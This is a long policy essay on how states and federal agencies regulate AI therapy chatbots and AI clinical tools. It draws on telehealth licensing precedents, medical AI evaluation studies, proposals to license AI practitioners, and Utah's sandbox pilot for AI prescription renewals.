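Suppose a woman in Illinois has moderate depression and can't get a therapy appointment for two months. Her doctor can prescribe Rejoyn, a depression app that the FDA cleared in 2024 for use alongside medication. In its main trial, Rejoyn improved symptoms more than a sham app did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Illinois bans companies from offering her the chatbot Therabot as therapy unless a licensed professional conducts the treatment. She can still describe her symptoms to ChatGPT, and the ban probably doesn't stop it from answering.

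This ranking is hard to defend on the evidence, because Therabot has a promising trial, while a general chatbot may have none as a depression treatment. It makes more sense as a ranking by accountability, since the doctor who prescribes Rejoyn can lose their license. But it still lets the woman use the product with the least clinical supervision of the three.

The first argument for banning therapy chatbots concerns the patients they are most likely to fail. A therapist can notice that a client has stopped sleeping, call a relative, or arrange a hospital bed. The therapists' associations that sponsored SB 903 argued that AI lacks the training, judgment and ethical accountability to do this safely, and that it can't reliably recognize a crisis. A company may also earn more when users stay longer, while a good therapist works toward the client no longer needing her. A state that waits for proof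 of harm may wait a long time, because nobody counts the people who felt reassured by a chatbot and never sought care.

The deaths that legislators cite support some kinds of regulation better than others. The committee's analysis describes Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide after months of using Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT. Setzer's mother alleges that a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist, which a rule on professional titles would address. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a therapist, so a ban on AI therapy might not have applied. Crisis procedures for general chatbots seem to address that problem much more directly.

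One argument against bans is that many people would otherwise get no help. Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care, according to research cited in the committee's analysis. Senator Steve Padilla, the sponsor of SB 903, acknowledged that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. A ban would also take away something people already use. In one survey, nearly half of the respondents with mental health problems had used a chatbot for support, and most of those users found it helpful. The survey is limited evidence that chatbots work as treatment, because people can feel helped without getting better.

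For mild or moderate depression, the argument for access seems stronger than the case for a complete ban, at least if the alternative is a two-month wait and the product has human backup. The case for a ban is much stronger for psychosis or active suicidal thoughts. The Illinois law applies the same rule to both groups. A legislature could instead let companies offer AI therapy for named conditions if they have run a trial, arranged human monitoring and accepted a duty to hand over patients in crisis.

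SB 903 came closest to such a route by relying partly on the FDA to judge quality. This spares a state the cost of evaluating therapy chatbots itself, but the state must then wait for the FDA, which had authorized none when its advisers met. A company with good trial results would still need a state's permission to treat patients, and it would need payment from the insurers that had refused to pay Pear.

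## What happened when telehealth met state licensing?

Before states faced questions about AI, they had to decide how to handle telehealth (also called telemedicine), in which doctors treat patients by telephone or video. These doctors already had licenses, but a license is valid only in the state that issued it, and some medical boards thought doctors should not prescribe for patients they had never met in person.

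### Care happens where the patient is

Suppose a psychiatrist in Ohio treats a student who then leaves for college in Michigan. To continue treatment by video, the psychiatrist generally needs a Michigan license, because the law treats the care as happening where the patient is. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission (2021), which runs an agreement among states to speed up licensing, calls this the "prevailing standard." Some states allow exceptions, such as occasional follow-up visits.

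The rule gives Michigan's board power over anyone who treats a patient who is in Michigan. If the doctor's location counted instead, a company could put all its doctors in the state with the most lenient board.

Licensing doctors in every state is expensive for a national service. State license fees range from $35 to $895, according to the commercial guide Physicians Thrive, and each state has its own renewal process and continuing education requirements. A company with 200 doctors would need 10,000 licenses for every doctor to take calls from all 50 states. Companies usually license each doctor in a few states and route calls by the patient's location.

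The same rule would cost an AI service much less, at least in fees. One product would need 50 licenses no matter how many patients it served, and the location of its servers wouldn't matter. The main expense would come from states that wanted the product to behave differently within their borders.

### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

Teladoc sells telephone consultations with doctors, mostly through employers. In Texas its doctors had Texas licenses, so the dispute there was about whether they could prescribe without examining the patient in person.

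A 2003 Texas Medical Board rule required doctors to reach a diagnosis before prescribing, through accepted practices "such as" taking a history, a physical examination and laboratory tests. In June 2011 the board wrote to Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. A state appeals court ruled in 2014 that the board had in effect changed "such as" to "including," which it could not do by letter. In January 2015 the board issued an emergency rule that explicitly required a face-to-face visit, but a state court blocked it. The board adopted the requirement through its normal procedure that April.

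Teladoc then sued in federal court under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Most of the board's members were physicians, so Teladoc could describe the rule as an agreement among its competitors. In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), the judge blocked the rule while the case continued.

The evidence on price favored Teladoc. A Teladoc consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a visit to a doctor and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. The board's only justification was quality, which it supported mainly with anecdotes, such as one about a sinus infection that a Teladoc doctor had treated as an ear problem. It also cited a study of Teladoc's users in California, but Ateev Mehrotra, one of the researchers, told the court that the board had presented hypotheses from the study's introduction as findings. In the study,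 6 percent of Teladoc calls for the three most common conditions led to follow-up care, compared with 13 percent of office visits and 20 percent of emergency room visits. Mehrotra later co-wrote the Bressman proposal to license AI as a practitioner.

Those figures don't prove that care by telephone was as good, because sicker patients probably went to an office or an emergency room instead. But the board was the one trying to restrict competition, and it had no better data.

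The ruling did not address whether the board had the immunity from antitrust law that state agencies often have, because the board had chosen not to claim it at that stage. The board later claimed immunity, but the judge rejected the claim in December 2015 because the state's oversight of the board was too limited (Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy, 2017). The board appealed, then dropped the appeal after the FTC and the Justice Department sided with Teladoc, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

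The legislature ended the dispute in May 2017. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Telemedicine and Telehealth* (2017), a doctor can take on a new patient by video, or by telephone if she also uses relevant images or medical records. Remote care must meet the same standard as in-person care, and no state agency may set a higher one. The doctor still needs a Texas license. A month later the FTC closed its own investigation of the board, explaining in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission On Commission Vote to Close Investigation* (2017) that the new law had overridden the board's rules.

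### Online eye tests

In South Carolina, the new entrant was online vision-testing software from Opternative, a Chicago company later renamed Visibly. The test measured how strong a person's lenses needed to be. Users had to be between 18 and 55 and to have had a lens prescription before. They stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions, much as they would with an eye chart. For $35, an eye doctor licensed in their state reviewed the results and decided whether to write a prescription.

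In 2016 the legislature banned lens prescriptions based solely on this kind of automated test. The state's optometrists' association had lobbied for the bill. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, saying it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry," but legislators overrode the veto by 98 to 1 and 39 to 3. The company's lawyers write in *How South Carolina's eye care laws are blocking telemedicine innovation* (2024) that the association later made a slide showing Opternative's name crossed out in red.

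The company sued, but almost ten years later, in January 2026, the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*. Two experts had explained that an in-person exam can catch glaucoma or signs of diabetes, and that a badly fitting contact lens can scar the eye before the patient feels anything. The court acknowledged that the experts' statements also contained support for the company, but this wasn't enough because the company had to disprove every conceivable reason for the law.

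The health concern is real, but it supports a narrower law than South Carolina's. The state could have required an eye examination every two years and allowed online renewals in between. It could also have treated eyeglasses more leniently than contact lenses, since glasses can't scar the cornea.

The test was available in 35 states, and the court described it as FDA approved. Neither fact protected the company, because the statute restricted what doctors could prescribe, not the company's software sales. A state that dislikes a clinical AI product could likewise forbid the clinicians it licenses to rely on that product.

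The two cases also came out differently because of who made the rules. Texas's board had to defend its rule with evidence, whereas South Carolina's legislature needed only a plausible reason. An AI company facing a legislative ban is closer to Opternative's position than to Teladoc's, unless its product mainly gives advice and it can raise a free-speech claim.

### The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact

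States have made it easier to get several licenses without giving up the place-of-patient rule. The FSMB finalized the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact in 2014. The first license under it came in April 2017, when a Wisconsin physician obtained one in Colorado, according to O'Reilly, in *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?*

A physician applies through a home state where she already holds a full license. She must live there, do at least a quarter of her practice there, work for an employer there, or use it as her residence for federal taxes. The home state checks her against nine common standards, including an accredited medical education, a specialty certificate, and a pass on each part of the national examination within three attempts. A criminal record, past discipline or an open investigation disqualifies her. If she qualifies, the home state issues a letter, and she chooses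 the other states where she wants a license.

The application fee for the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact is $700. The letter of qualification takes 38 days on average and the licenses another 22, according to the Compact Commission's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026). North Carolina recently became an active member, and its medical board now issues compact licenses in nine days on average, according to the board's president in *IMLC's positive impact on North Carolina* (Rao-Patel, 2026). The board previously told applicants to allow up to 120 days.

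By August 2026, 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam had joined, although four of these 46 members were not yet taking part. Members had issued more than 220,000 licenses to more than 65,000 physicians, who held four each on average.

The physician gets a set of ordinary state licenses. She pays each state's fee, meets its continuing education requirements and follows its practice act. Nurses have a more generous arrangement. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* describes how an eligible nurse can practice in any participating state.

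States that disagree about abortion can belong to the physicians' compact because it doesn't change any state's medical practice act, but the disagreement still makes some doctors nervous. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission says that Washington's medical commission periodically reminds physicians, especially obstetricians, that they can convert a compact license into one issued through the traditional process.

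Boards in the compact can exchange investigative files. If a physician's home state suspends or revokes her license, her other compact licenses automatically get the same status. If a different member state does so, the rest are normally suspended for 90 days while the other boards decide what to do. By the end of July 2026, boards had disciplined 175 of the 65,558 physicians who had used the compact. That rate is low, but physicians with a disciplinary record can't use the compact, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the boards share information.

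### What the pandemic waivers did

In 2020 nearly every state let at least some out-of-state doctors treat its residents without a new license. Most of these waivers ended along with the states' emergencies.

The waivers mainly helped people keep a doctor they already had, like the student in Michigan, and did not create a national market for doctors. Mehrotra and colleagues found that about 5 percent of the Medicare patients who used telemedicine in the first half of 2021 saw a clinician in another state. More than half of those visits involved people who lived near a state border, and most of the patients had also seen the same clinician in person.

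Most of the evidence on quality comes from telehealth in general. Nakamoto and colleagues compared Medicare patients in health systems that used telehealth heavily with those in systems that used it little. Patients in the heavy-use systems had about 2 percent more visits, about 3 percent fewer emergency room visits, and slightly higher costs. These results are reassuring about telehealth as an addition to ordinary care, but they are much weaker evidence about a company whose patients never see anyone in person.

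Access to telehealth also depends on who pays for it. Medicare's temporary telehealth rules lapsed for 41 days in the fall of 2025, and telehealth use fell by 40 percent in some states, according to Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities*, even though no doctor lost a license during that time.

### Controlled drugs

Federal law is stricter about drugs that people may misuse or sell. Ryan Haight died at 18 from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. A 2008 law named after him generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The law also set out how the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could make exceptions, including through a special registration for telemedicine.

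The DEA took 18 years to create that registration. In March 2020 it suspended the examination requirement because of the pandemic and then extended the suspension four times. Its final rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the suspension lasts until August 15. Qualified practitioners will be able to register to prescribe the less tightly controlled drugs to patients they have never met. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors, will be able to prescribe those patients Schedule II drugs, which include stimulants such as Adderall.

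They will also need a separate DEA registration for each state where they have patients, unless they are exempt, and they will have to check databases showing what other controlled drugs a patient has received. Vaidya (2026), in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*, reports that telehealth lobbyists think parts of the rule could reduce access.

### Cerebral and Done

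The startups Cerebral and Done show what can go wrong even when every prescriber has a license. Both grew quickly during the pandemic by treating ADHD online, often with stimulants.

Federal prosecutors said leaders of the telehealth company Done told clinicians to prescribe Adderall to people who did not qualify for it, kept first appointments under 30 minutes, and discouraged follow-up by refusing to pay clinicians for it. An automatic refill feature let patients keep getting medication without another appointment. Prosecutors said Done arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in more than $100 million. In November 2025 a jury in San Francisco convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances.

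In 2024, Cerebral agreed to pay about $3.7 million to resolve an investigation into business practices that, according to prosecutors, encouraged clinicians to prescribe stimulants improperly. The company was not convicted of any crime.

A board could discipline the clinicians, but the telehealth company had no license to take away, and neither did the management companies behind investor-backed practices. The telehealth company decided how long clinicians had with a patient, what information they saw and what it paid them for. This supports the Cicero Institute's idea of licensing the company, since an AI company would control even more of each visit.

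In 2025 the DEA proposed a similar rule that would have required both telehealth platforms and their prescribers to register with it, but it dropped the requirement for platforms from the final rule "at this time." Prosecutors can still charge a company, as they did Done's executives, but by then the company may have sold millions of pills.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Texas handled telehealth sensibly when it stopped regulating the channel and required the same quality of care in person or remotely. A similar rule for AI, which would let software treat patients if it met the standard that applies to doctors, has some appeal.

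Telehealth is a limited precedent for AI because it changed only how doctors communicated with patients. The doctor on the telephone had still been to medical school, passed the licensing exam and finished a residency, and she could lose her license. All of those protections stayed in place when Texas dropped the face-to-face requirement. If a state drops the requirement that a human make the decision, it loses them all at once and has only "the same standard of care" to replace them, which courts mostly apply after someone has been hurt.

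A Teladoc doctor could also tell when a phone call was not enough and send the patient to an office. An autonomous system has to detect when a case is beyond its limits, and that ability is harder to check than whether it recommends the right dose.

The online eye test is a closer comparison because software did the measuring, but a doctor could still look at the results and refuse to prescribe. Nobody has yet tested in telehealth what happens when no human is involved.

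One lesson from telehealth that applies directly to AI is that temporary permission is hard to withdraw once patients depend on it. The DEA's pandemic exception will have lasted more than seven years by the time it ends. A state that lets an AI service treat thousands of people in a regulatory sandbox may face the same pressure to keep extending the permission, whatever the results.

### What a compact for AI would have to share

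The physicians' compact works because states agreed on most of what makes someone a doctor before they signed it. They have no such agreement about AI. The ALEC draft would make a state accept many companies licensed elsewhere, even if the states had not agreed on common tests. An AI compact would need to settle at least the items in this table.

| Physicians' compact | Possible counterpart for an AI service |
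|---|---|
| A home state checks the application | A lead state examines the service for the others |
| Accredited training and a national examination | Common tests and a common period of supervised use |
| Criminal and disciplinary history | A record of harmful errors, including those of earlier versions |
| One license number for one person | An exact description of the model, its instructions and its safety checks |
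| Discipline in one state affects licenses in others | A warning or suspension in one state reaches the others |

The choice of lead state matters more for companies than for physicians, because a company can incorporate anywhere, while a doctor has few reasons to move to a state with an easier board. The rule that a doctor may qualify through a state where she does a quarter of her practice could help. If a company had to apply in a state where it had many patients, the lead state would at least be protecting its own residents.

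Sharing discipline would also be more urgent and more difficult for AI. A careless physician with four licenses can harm only as many people as she has time to see. If an update to an AI service starts turning weekly doses into daily ones, it can do so in every member state on the same night, and a state that waits for its own complaints would act too late. But if the errors come from one clinic's outdated records, an automatic suspension everywhere would cut off patients in 40 states who were getting good care. Member states would have to share error reports within hours and then work out whether the fault lay in the product or in one place that used it.

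## What would an AI system have to show before it could practice?

An AI compact would need common tests, but existing proposals differ on what a system should have to pass. Bergman and colleagues would start with the USMLE, the licensing exam that doctors take. In the example Bergman gave Penn LDI, an AI system for a rural clinic would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps and take any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases.

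Bressman and colleagues want new "AI national board examinations" that test each competence separately, according to Penn LDI's table of their proposal. A system that passes would enter an "AI residency," a supervised pilot in a nationally accredited center.

The Cicero Institute's bill would have the director of the state agency publish benchmarks, but it doesn't specify an exam. A company would normally get a full license after two years if its service did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. A company that could show this sooner could apply early. If the agency missed its deadline for the first decision, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional license for up to 90 days and could start treating patients before any official had judged its evidence.

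| Proposal | Before treating patients | Supervised practice | Standard | After licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman and colleagues | Doctors' licensing and specialty exams | A set number of reviewed cases | At least the median human exam score, then adequate performance | Renewal every year or two |
| Bressman and colleagues | New exams for each competence | A pilot in an accredited center | Minimum scores | Updated tests every year |
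| Cicero Institute | Benchmarks the state chooses | Two years in a sandbox, with physician review if the state asks for it | A reasonably prudent human provider | A performance report every year |

The Cicero standard is the hardest to turn into a number. Courts apply it one case at a time, asking what a reasonably prudent provider would have done, and there is no published error rate for such a provider. A state that wanted to license the hospital's telephone agent would first have to find out how often night nurses miss heart attacks, which few hospitals have counted. The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing some devices with "a median clinician in practice," according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), and that clinician's performance would also have to be measured.

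### What an exam score shows

An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on USMLE questions in 2023. By August 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, had announced a score of 100 percent, Fierce Healthcare reported. Bergman's threshold would therefore keep out very few leading models, and a board could not use the exam to determine which of them was safest. Since 2022, the USMLE's administrators have also reported results for its first step only as pass or fail, so applying the threshold would require them to supply a median that they no longer give to test-takers.

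A licensing exam works for people because it samples their knowledge. A medical student who can answer several hundred questions about kidneys, hearts and infections has almost certainly learned a great deal that the exam left out. Examiners also rely on things they don't test, including her years with patients and everyday abilities such as reading a calendar or noticing that someone is frightened.

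Those assumptions are weaker for a model, which may have seen the questions, or close copies of them, in its training data. Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested this in 2025 by replacing the correct answer to multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers." A doctor who understood the question would still know that the remaining options were wrong. All six models they tested, which are now old, did worse, with accuracy falling by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The change also makes the questions harder for people, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized answers, but it suggests that part of their scores came from recognizing familiar patterns.

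AI models have more room to improve on tests built around conversations. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, 262 physicians helped write grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60 percent. Newer models score higher, but a test like this grades written answers to written messages, and no patient acts on the answers.

### The Oxford study

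The best evidence that patients may not benefit from the knowledge a model shows on exams comes from Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. Each person had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

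| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and did worse at naming a condition. Some left out important symptoms. Others got a list of possible causes that included the right one but picked another. Two people described a brain hemorrhage to the chatbot in similar words, but one got advice to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room.

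The main lesson for licensing is that a board should test a product with the kind of people who will use it. The Oxford team also tried simulated patients in place of real participants. These are much cheaper, but they did better than the real participants and predicted poorly where real people would fail.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to current products. The participants were acting out scenarios, and the three models date from 2024. A newer system may ask about the missing symptom instead of waiting for the user to mention it. A registered trial listed by Syfrah has a similar design. It assigns lay people to either the DeepSeek model or a search engine, and would help show whether the problem persists.

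Studies from 2026 that test newer models without live users report very different error rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 112 written cases, and the chatbots underestimated the urgency of about 6 percent of the emergencies. In another study, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies.

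*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) suggests that the form of the test explains part of the second figure. When the researchers let models answer naturally, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points. When they made models choose among the letters A to D, some models failed cases they could otherwise handle. But a closer replication of the original study did not support the simple claim that natural conversation fixes the problem. A board that copied the format of a human exam could fail a safe product or pass an unsafe one because of the answer format.

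### What a human exam leaves out

The FDA's August paper lists abilities that examiners assume a doctor has. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, describes ten areas to test. These include whether a product stays within its permitted job when a user tries to manipulate it, and whether it gives the same advice when someone rephrases the question or reorders the symptoms. The paper also counts too much caution as a failure. That matters for the telephone agent, which could avoid missing heart attacks by sending every caller to the emergency room.

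Exam questions are harder to keep secret from software than from people. A student sees each question once and can't remember all of them. When a hospital tests a model over the internet, every question goes to the model company's servers and could end up in the training data for the next version. The board would need either contracts that forbid this or a steady supply of new questions, for the first test and every repeat.

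An AI system's mistakes are also spread differently from those of human professionals. Suppose the average triage nurse and the telephone agent both miss 2 percent of heart attacks. The nurses miss different patients, because one is tired and another has never seen an unusual case. All copies of the agent share the same weaknesses, so its 2 percent may be mostly women who report jaw pain and nausea. An average score would hide this, and calling a second hospital that uses the same agent would not help a woman with those symptoms. But a consistent mistake is easier to find in pooled records than a thousand individual lapses, and one correction can fix it everywhere. A test should therefore report results for groups of patients and types of symptoms, and a product should have to pass in each group that its license covers.

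### Results from real clinics

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model, Bergman's example of misleading vendor figures, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model. The team measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random scores would do so 50 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but the team found 63 percent. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

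Generative models have since been tested more carefully in Kenya. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool reads the notes during a visit and shows a red warning if it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

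A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failures within 14 days occurred in 2.2 percent of patients with AI support and 2.0 percent without it, ReachMD reported, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clinicians' decisions did improve, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

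The two findings are compatible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, and only about 200 patients had a treatment failure, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or a small harm. But a study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to doubt reviews of written records. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a model. Academic physicians who read the notes afterward preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Models write well, so a plan revised with their help can look better on paper than it is for the patient.

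In all of these studies a clinician made the decisions. The closest test of a system that talks to patients by itself is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, 100 adults chatted with AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google, before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and presented possible diagnoses. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk.

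The physicians never had to stop a conversation between AMIE and a patient. Eight weeks later, the researchers compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the final diagnosis in the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. The right diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56 percent of patients and on the list for 90 percent. Reviewers who did not know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective.

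This result is much better than one would expect from the Oxford study, probably in part because AMIE led the conversation and asked for the information it needed. It still falls short of justifying an independent license. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Patients had to have a computer and speak English as their primary language. There was no comparison group, and many of the researchers worked for Google. AMIE also told one patient that a past operation was still to come, a kind of mistake that medical exams don't test for.

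### How many supervised cases are enough?

Bergman's "set patient volume" could mean a hundred cases or a hundred thousand, and the right number depends on how rare the dangerous mistakes are. If a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If AMIE's true rate of stops were 3 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 conversations without one, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the Boston result rules out only rates above roughly 3 percent.

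If a system handles *n* cases in a row without a serious error, a board can be confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the system would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. For one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

An agent's record on supervised calls can mislead because emergencies are rare. If one caller in 200 is having a heart attack, 3,000 supervised calls will include about 15 heart attacks, perhaps two or three of them with unusual symptoms. The agent could miss every unusual case and still be right on 99.9 percent of calls. A board could set separate minimums for the conditions that matter most, using old recordings and trained actors to supply enough cases. It would then have better evidence of how the agent handles heart attacks than it has for most new doctors, who may see only a handful during residency.

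The size of the test an AI system must pass should depend on both how many patients it might serve and what care they would otherwise get. Scale is the main reason to test software more strictly than a doctor. A doctor who makes one serious error in 1,000 cases may harm a few patients a year, while a service with the same error rate and a million cases would harm a thousand. But if those patients would otherwise see a doctor with that error rate, the service does no more harm per patient. If they would otherwise go to a clinic with no doctor, a board that waits for 30,000 error-free cases may do more harm than it prevents.

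### A yearly license and a monthly update

The results of the Kenyan trial appeared in June 2026, 11 months after it enrolled its last patient. AI companies had released several generations of models in the meantime. A license that depended on such a trial would usually cover a product that its developer no longer sold.

The Boston study met this problem on a smaller scale. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE was responding too slowly. They expected performance to suffer only slightly and may well have been right, but the 100 conversations without a stop were now split evenly between two models. Fifty conversations without a stop are only enough to rule out stop rates above about 6 percent for each model.

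Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner* that Bressman and colleagues criticize device regulation for relying on a one-time review. But their own yearly retest could still miss changes for up to a year. The Cicero bill also relies on yearly reports, although companies would have to report adverse events and serious malfunctions as well. It would require a company to keep a copy of every version for two years so that the state can rerun an old decision, but it exempts outside models that the company can't access, and those are often the part that changed.

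Retesting should therefore depend on what has changed as well as on the date. The FDA already does something like this when it approves foreseeable device updates in advance. A licensing board could use a rule along these lines:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| A different underlying model | All exams again, then a new period of supervised cases |
| New instructions or safety checks | All exams for the functions they could affect |
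| A new function or group of patients | An application to widen the license |
| An urgent safety fix | Immediate release, with testing within days |
| No announced change | A small set of test cases every night |

The nightly test is for changes that nobody told the deployer about. Innolitics' founder proposed it to the FDA in 2024 as a way to notice when a model company had altered its product. It would probably catch the renewal service changing weekly tablets to daily ones if the test set included a weekly drug. Without the exception for urgent fixes, a strict rule would keep patients on a version with a known fault while the corrected one waited for its exam.

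A new supervised period every month would be expensive. If a physician spends five minutes on each of 3,000 cases, each period takes 250 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $37,500 a month, or $450,000 a year. A service with a million visits a year would pay 45 cents per visit, but one with 10,000 would pay $45, which is more than Teladoc used to charge for a consultation.

Running the old and new versions side by side would reduce the number of cases physicians have to review. The old version keeps treating patients while the new one receives the same information and its answers stay hidden. Physicians review only the cases where the two disagree. If the versions disagree on 2 percent of 3,000 renewals, physicians have 60 cases to read. The method can't find mistakes that both versions make. It also works better for prescriptions than for conversations, because a new telephone agent might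 have asked the woman about her breathing, and the recording of the old agent's call doesn't contain her answer.

Like Bergman's plan, the Cicero bill would charge companies fees, and it would set them high enough to pay for the sandbox and monitoring. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, whose plan also combines exams with supervised practice, suggest public-private partnerships, according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026).

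Fees paid to an agency may not cover the cost of the reviewing physicians, and a rural clinic that has lost its doctors can't provide its own. Whoever causes the retest should pay for it. A company that replaces its model could run the common exams once and share the results with the developers of every product built on it, while each developer pays for its own product's supervised cases. If the company refuses, the clinic would have to pay for the tests itself or stop using the service when the old model is withdrawn.

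## What has Utah learned from letting AI renew prescriptions?

Utah let an AI system start supervised practice without first passing an exam. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant, that allowed the company's software to handle prescription renewals for real patients while doctors checked its decisions. The doctors have mostly agreed with the software. But in November 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the state has learned very little about how the software performs by itself.

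### How Utah set aside its own rules

The pilot rests on the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a statute that is otherwise fairly strict about AI. A company can't escape a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI. The statute also doesn't permit anyone to provide a licensed service through generative AI "without meeting the requirements of the regulated occupation." It defines a license as a permission that depends on a person's qualifications, so software could not get an ordinary license.

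The same statute created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a regulatory sandbox for it to run. The office can set aside a state rule only if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board advises. A pilot can last 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

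Doctronic did not get a license. In the signed contract, which still has the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to enforce three kinds of rules:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, as it applies to the software's renewals
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients
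- the rules that would let it discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, if the doctor has no direct contact with patients

The last promise weakens a safeguard that the state advertises. The AI office says a physician's name appears on every renewal, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order." A patient could still sue that physician, but the division has agreed not to discipline a physician whose only role was to be named on a renewal that the software sent without prior review. A physician who reviews a case carelessly is probably not protected, because reviewing goes beyond being named.

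### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, once a week, and her prescription has run out. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the drug, dose and schedule from the label and compares them with her prescription history in Surescripts, a national network. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. This check makes it less likely that the software will renew a weekly tablet with instructions to take it daily.

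Next the software asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the usual lab tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. She can ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from AI, can also refer the renewal to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

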